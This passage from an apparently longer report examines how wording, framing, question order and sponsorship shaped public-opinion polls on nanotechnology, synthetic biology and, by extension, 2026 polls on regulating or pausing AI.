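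Average concern was 3.64 among respondents who had not read the arguments and 3.66 among those who had. But individualists who had read them were less concerned than those who had not (3.57 against 3.66), while communitarians who had read them were more concerned (3.76 against 3.63). White and nonwhite respondents also differed more among those who had read the arguments, as did people with low and high fear of environmental risks in general. The gap between hierarchs and egalitarians grew as well, but not by a statistically significant amount.

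The arguments also made people's answers to related questions more consistent. Reliability, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.68 without the arguments and 0.84 with them. Kahan and colleagues were not surprised, since only 8% of the sample had known more than a little about nanotechnology. The lower figure is what one would expect if many people were forming their answers more or less on the spot.

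Their evidence for the role of culture was weaker in one respect. When they adjusted for sex, race, education, party, prior knowledge and fear of environmental risks, neither cultural scale significantly predicted concern, even among people who had read the arguments. Fear of environmental risks and prior knowledge were the strongest predictors. The researchers could reply that people's values shape this fear, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect they were looking for.

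Another 800 people read the same two arguments, now attributed to invented policy experts. Each expert had a photograph and a list of books that signalled their values, such as *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. When an egalitarian expert argued for suspension and a hierarchical one for development, egalitarian and hierarchical respondents moved further apart. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarians became the more favourable group. The division almost vanished when respondents were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side. The researchers conceded that a complete swap was unlikely outside a laboratory.

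A third experiment varied which use of nanotechnology people had in mind. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that emphasizing consumer goods made individualists more favourable and egalitarians and communitarians more worried, while emphasizing pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Presenting nanotechnology as a defence against other dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons, made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier. A message about companies profiting from cleaning up the environment failed to bring the groups together, though the researchers had hoped it would appeal to everyone.

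These findings make it harder to call any statement neutral. Hart's text mentioned consumer goods, the environment and national security, so respondents may have reacted to different parts of it. A list with equal numbers of benefits and risks could still favour one side if its examples appealed more to some people than to others.

### A slower way of informing people

The year before the first Hart poll, the Project had tried giving people more time. *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (Macoubrie, 2005) reported on 177 people who met in 12 groups in Spokane, Dallas and Cleveland. They filled in a questionnaire and read a briefing paper of up to four pages. Each person then privately wrote concerns and hoped-for benefits on cards. After that, the group talked for about 40 minutes and filled in a second questionnaire. The whole session took an hour and a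 half.

The paper had four versions. One gave a general overview, one covered medicine and industry, one covered consumer goods and food, and one covered the use of nanotechnology and biotechnology to enhance the human body. All four described the government bodies that might oversee the technology. Several nanoscientists checked the papers for accuracy, and people new to the subject checked that they were clear.

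| 2005 discussion groups | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 16 | 41 |
| Risks greater | 5 | 15 |
| About equal | 14 | 30 |
| Don't know | 65 | 14 |

As in the Hart polls, most of the undecided formed an opinion. But among those who took a side, the share who thought the benefits would outweigh the risks only fell from 76% before the session to 73% after it, whereas in Hart's 2007 poll it fell from 75% to 58%. The share who thought a temporary ban on new nanotechnology products would be an overreaction rose from 36% to 76%, mostly because fewer people answered "don't know".

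The results may have causes other than the extra time and discussion. The groups read different material from Hart's respondents, and people willing to spend an evening or afternoon on nanotechnology may be more open to it than the average person who answers the phone. Macoubrie had no comparison group that met without reading the papers. Participants also chose their own session times, which determined which of the four versions they read, so assignment to the versions was not fully random.

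### Informing respondents about AI

The implications for AI polls are again inferences. A short statement would probably move opinion on AI as a whole less than it moved opinion on nanotechnology, because far fewer people start without a view. Hart's best-informed respondents barely moved towards risk, but in the 2007 experiment, people who already knew something about nanotechnology differed most between the two conditions. Their concern was 2.73 with the arguments and 3.35 without. Both findings rest on a few dozen people, so neither is conclusive. Large shifts would be less surprising on a narrow subject, such as a proposed rule for testing AI models.

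A pollster who wanted to measure the effect of information could give one random group a definition of the subject and another group the same definition plus a description of the subject's benefits and risks. The order of the benefits and risks should vary at random, and so should the examples, since a paragraph about lost jobs and one about AI systems escaping human control might alarm different people. If the poll attributes a warning to a scientist or the head of an AI company, some respondents may be reacting to the speaker rather than to the warning itself. The pollster could check by leaving the name out for a random half of respondents.

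Such tests need larger samples than Hart's. With 1,000 people split into two equal groups and shares near 30%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 5.7 points. To test whether information makes the views of two equally large parts of the public diverge, pollsters would have to compare four groups of 250, which doubles that margin to 11.4 points. Reducing it to 5.7 again would take about 4,000 people.

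Hart Research, Kahan's team and Macoubrie all measured opinion in the same session in which they gave people the information. A poll on AI could question both groups again a month later. If a 10-point difference between them had shrunk to 3 points, the informed answers would poorly predict what the public would think after a long national debate.

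## Asking whom people trust and what rules they want

Most of Hart Research Associates' respondents knew little about nanotechnology, but nearly all said they understood what the agencies that might regulate it do. In 2007, 94% said so of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and 89% of both the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture. Hart also asked how much confidence people had in each agency, and in business, to maximize the benefits and minimize the risks of scientific and technological advances. The table shows the percentages who had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence.

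| Body | 2006 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration | 61 | 58 | 60 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 54 | 57 | 59 |
| Department of Agriculture | 69 | 59 | 58 |
| Business | 49 | 44 | 47 |

Business came last every year. The Department of Agriculture's rating fell 10 points between 2006 and 2007, the only change well beyond sampling error. Worry about food may have contributed, since 61% of respondents in 2007 thought the food supply had become less safe over the previous five years. But the FDA also oversees food, and its rating fell by only 3 points, which chance could explain.

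These opinions are probably firmer than opinions of the technology. In 2007, no more than 4% of respondents failed to rate any of the four bodies, while 51% had no initial view on nanotechnology. But someone who knows the FDA from medicines may never have thought about how it would handle nanomaterials, and their answer would then mostly reflect the agency's general reputation.

### Confidence and job approval

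Hart Research also asked how well each agency was doing its job, and calculated approval only among people who said they understood the agency's role. Approval of the FDA fell nine points between 2006 and 2007, from 58% to 49%, three times as much as confidence in it fell. In Hart's 2009 poll, 41% approved of the Department of Energy's work, but 55% had confidence in its ability to manage new technology.

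The approval question is about an agency's record, and the confidence question is about its ability to handle new technology. The answer choices could also widen the gap. Hart Research counted "only fair" as a negative answer on job approval but "a fair amount" as a positive answer on confidence, so it could have counted the same lukewarm person as disapproving of an agency and confident in it.

Another weakness of the longer approval trend is that it combines results from different pollsters. FDA approval fell from 68% in 2003 to 48% in 2009, but the figures up to 2004 came from the polling firm Harris Interactive and the 2005 figure from the Harvard School of Public Health. Differences between pollsters may explain some of the fall, but not the 9-point drop between Hart's own polls of 2006 and 2007.

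### One government or several agencies

In 2013 Hart Research asked about "the federal government" instead of separate agencies, and only 33% expressed confidence in it. More people expressed confidence in business (50%), non-governmental organizations (46%) and university scientists (69%). Comparing these figures with the 2009 results could suggest that trust in government had collapsed and that people had come to trust business more.

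The new wording could have produced much of the difference. The name of an agency may bring drug approvals or pollution rules to mind, while "the federal government" also covers Congress, the president and party politics. Public trust may also have fallen. Confidence in business rose only from 47% to 50%, within sampling error, so a general loss of faith in institutions is unlikely, but a loss of faith in government alone would not have affected the business figure. Hart Research could have separated the two explanations by asking a random half of the 2013 sample about the FDA and the other half about the federal government.

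### Three questions about regulating synthetic biology

Support for federal regulation of synthetic biology research also depended on the question. The figures are percentages of all adults.

| Poll | Choice offered | For federal regulation | Against it, or for the alternative | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Agree or disagree that the federal government should regulate it | 66 | 21 | 13 |
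| 2010 | Federal regulation or voluntary guidelines | 52 | 36 | 12 |
| 2013 | Federal regulation or voluntary guidelines | 45 | 43 | 12 |

In 2009, interviewers introduced the question by telling people that "the creation of synthetic life forms may be very close" and that researchers expected to make an artificial organism within months. They asked people to answer with that in mind. An introduction like this makes the subject seem urgent just before people decide whether the government should act.

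The agree-or-disagree format probably raised support too. Some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. Disagreeing can also take more effort, because respondents have to think of an alternative themselves.

In the announcement from Pew Charitable Trusts, Hart's president, Geoffrey Garin, said that a "strong majority" wanted federal regulation regardless of their awareness of synthetic biology or their view of its risks. Agreement was 66% among people who had heard a lot about it and 65% among those who had heard nothing. The similar figures could reflect a real consensus, but they would also appear if many people in every group tended to agree with whatever statement they were given.

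The later question added the option of voluntary guidelines that industry and government would develop together. Because the question changed, the drop from 66% to 52% doesn't show that support fell between 2009 and 2010. The 7-point drop from 2010 to 2013 is better evidence of a real change, since the wording stayed the same and the drop exceeded the sampling-error threshold of about 4.6 points.

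The parties' views also moved apart. Live Science's *One-Third of Americans Back Ban on Synthetic Biology* gives the 2010 figures by party, and Hart's report gives the 2013 figures.

| Party | 2010: federal regulation | 2010: voluntary guidelines | 2013: federal regulation | 2013: voluntary guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64 | 28 | 60 | 31 |
| Independents | 49 | 37 | 39 | 45 |
| Republicans | 42 | 44 | 32 | 56 |

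In 2006, by contrast, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies reported that opinions on who should oversee new technology did not differ by party. That poll used a different question, and 55% of respondents saw a role for the federal government and 54% for universities and independent researchers. The president was a Republican in 2006 and a Democrat in 2010 and 2013, which may also have affected each party's views on federal oversight.

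Many people who distrusted the federal government still wanted it to regulate. In 2013, 64% of adults had little confidence in the federal government, and 38% of that group preferred federal regulation to voluntary guidelines. People who held both views made up about 24% of all adults, more than half of the 45% who wanted federal regulation.

### The choice between research and a ban

In 2010 Hart Research asked people to choose between two statements about synthetic biology. One was that it should move forward, but with more research into its possible effects on people and the environment. The other was that research on it should be banned "until we better understand its implications and risks". Moving forward with more research got 63% and a ban got 33%. The 2013 results were almost the same, at 61% and 34%.

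Maynard objected that the second option didn't make much sense, because "you can't do safety research on something that doesn't exist". He thought it forced people to take mental shortcuts, so the answers might reflect the question more than their attitudes. (He also wrote that interviewers had alternated the order of benefits and risks in the synthetic biology statement. If so, the order can't explain the overall shift towards risk after people heard it.)

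His objection is strong if the ban covered all research, as the wording implied. But some respondents may have understood it as a ban only on new organisms while scientists studied existing ones. The first option also combined going ahead with doing more safety research. Someone content with the safety research already under way had no option that fitted, so the 63% does not measure support for the field as it was.

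*Live Science*'s headline was about the third of respondents who backed a ban, while the press release in R&D World's *The public looks at synthetic biology* (2010) began with the two-thirds who wanted the work to continue. In the release, David Rejeski said the survey clearly showed a need for more attention to safety and security.

### Opinions of particular uses

People's reactions varied widely when Hart Research Associates described particular uses of synthetic biology. The firm's slides give the wording and results for 2010 and 2013.

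| Poll | Use | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Making flu vaccine faster | 59 | 34 |
| 2010 | Making cows and pigs grow faster | 20 | 74 |
| 2013 | Altering mosquitoes to control disease | 51 | 37 |
| 2013 | Fertilizer that speeds up root growth | 41 | 52 |
| 2013 | Food additives made by bacteria | 33 | 61 |

In both of the 2010 descriptions, synthetic biology would speed up production. Manufacturers could make a vaccine in weeks instead of months, and animals would mature in four months instead of eight. Speed alone evidently did not win people over. The vaccine would obviously benefit respondents, while the faster-growing animals would mainly help farmers produce meat sooner.

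Maynard suspected that the questions brought out existing concerns about disease and food, and revealed less about people's views of synthetic biology itself. The same could be true of the answers about food additives in 2013. Rejeski told *Live Science* that people worry more about a technology the closer it comes to being something they eat. Hart's 2007 poll on nanotechnology gives him some support, as 29% would not buy food enhanced with it and 13% would not use enhanced food containers. But *Live Science* overstated this result when it reported that people "had no problem" with the containers, since only 12% said they would use them and 73% wanted more information first.

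The mosquito figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Hart Research told people about releases of altered mosquitoes in Brazil and the Cayman Islands, then asked whether they would support a local release if a mosquito-borne disease became a problem in their area. For the other uses, it asked whether each was a hopeful or a worrying development. Some people might dislike the idea of altered mosquitoes and still accept them during an outbreak.

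### Whom people trust to handle AI

Like Hart Research's 2013 poll, polls on AI often ask about the government as a whole. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

Distrust changed little overall, but Democrats replaced Republicans as the more distrustful party. Pew Research Center found that distrust fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as president in the meantime, so many respondents were probably judging the administration as much as the government's ability to regulate. In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither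 party to do a good job (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Companies fared little better. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of the adults in Pew's 2026 survey distrusted companies on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The second figure may be higher because Quinnipiac asked about the leaders instead of the companies.

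AI has no regulator as familiar as the FDA, so pollsters can't repeat Hart's questions about well-known agencies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the closest substitute. Respondents picked up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA, compared with 48% for independent experts and 21% for AI companies. Respondents could trust a body and still leave it out of their top three, so these figures don't measure confidence in each body. The Hart results suggest that a named agency might also get a better rating than "the U.S. government", but a pollster would need a split-sample experiment to test this.

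### The same AI policy in different words

Polls can find majority or minority support for stopping the development of more powerful AI, depending on the answers they offer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

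The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows a similar difference within one survey. The institute, a polling and research group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's.

| Poll | Choices | Support for stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support for a pause until proven safe | Just under 67 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban or no regulation | 63 |
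| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban or mandatory safety standards | 21 |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including slowing down | 30 |

The three organizations surveyed different groups at different times, so wording may not explain all of the differences in their results. But the AI Policy Institute got both of its figures from the same people. At least 42% of its respondents chose a ban over no regulation but did not choose it over mandatory standards. Most of the people who seemed to support the ban may therefore have wanted some form of protection more than the ban itself.

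In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three-quarters of adults also supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both that and a pause. Someone can accept both policies without contradiction, so a question about one policy measures how many people would accept it, which can be far more than would prefer it to another.

Maynard's objection also applies to these questions. Nobody can fully test a system that does not exist, so a ban that lasts until researchers prove more powerful systems safe might never end. The objection is weaker here than for synthetic biology in 2010, because researchers can study today's AI models during a ban on stronger ones. A pollster could make the choice clearer by saying which research would continue and what evidence would end the ban.

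Agree-or-disagree questions are also common in AI polls. The AI Policy Institute found 82% to 86% agreement with three statements about keeping AI under human control, including 86% for a guaranteed off switch. In its eight questions in other formats, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The format may have contributed to the difference, but the policies may have too, since few people would object to an off switch when the question mentions no drawback.

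*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to publish the results for only one such statement. About 70% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two views are compatible, and at least 21% of respondents must have agreed with both.

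### Party differences on AI rules

General questions about regulating AI produce larger party gaps than questions about specific safeguards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only 1 to 6 points on its main safety questions, and Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

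Asking whether the government has done "too little" encourages people to judge those in office, which could explain part of the larger gap. Republicans also seem more willing to accept binding rules for AI than they were for synthetic biology. In 2013, only 32% of them chose federal regulation over voluntary guidelines, while in 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 61% preferred government-led safety standards for AI to company-led ones. The alternatives were not quite the same, though, because the government would have helped write the voluntary guidelines in Hart's question.

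### Who pays for the poll

Campaign groups use polls to press for new laws. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network saying that voters' concerns are "why we need AI legislation now". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, tells lawmakers that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. That figure doesn't show which rules they would accept or what they would give up for them.

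Independent polls, however, find much the same general demand for regulation. Navigator Research, which also publishes advice on political messages, found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, and 65% in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, higher than any AI Policy Institute result outside its agree-or-disagree questions. A sponsor's influence may be easier to see in the choices it offers and the numbers it promotes. For example, opponents of a ban could cite the AI Policy Institute's 21%, while supporters could cite its 63%.

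The order of questions matters too. The published results of *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, begin with a question on whether AI could be used dangerously, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail users, followed by one on whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. If respondents saw the questions in that order, the first could have encouraged them to answer yes to the second, much as Hart's introduction on artificial life could have influenced answers in 2009.

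The sampling also differs. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join, while AP-NORC drew its respondents from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. Even after weighting, people who volunteer for surveys may differ from the public in their views on technology.

### Whether support survives a cost

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents favoured safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of respondents in the same poll wanted companies to stop or slow down, so many of them may have seen slower development as a benefit rather than a drawback they would accept in exchange for safety.

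A poll tests support for caution more seriously when it raises the possibility of losing to China. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), about 80% of voters still preferred careful development, while 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that the preference for caution is fairly robust, though the question did not say how far behind the United States might fall.

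Opinion on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, changed much more when pollsters asked more specific questions. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

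Pollsters could test support for AI safety rules in the same way, by giving random groups different prices for an AI service or different delays to a medical treatment developed with AI. If support stayed near 86% at every price and delay, that would be much stronger evidence that people wanted the rules enough to accept higher prices and longer waits.
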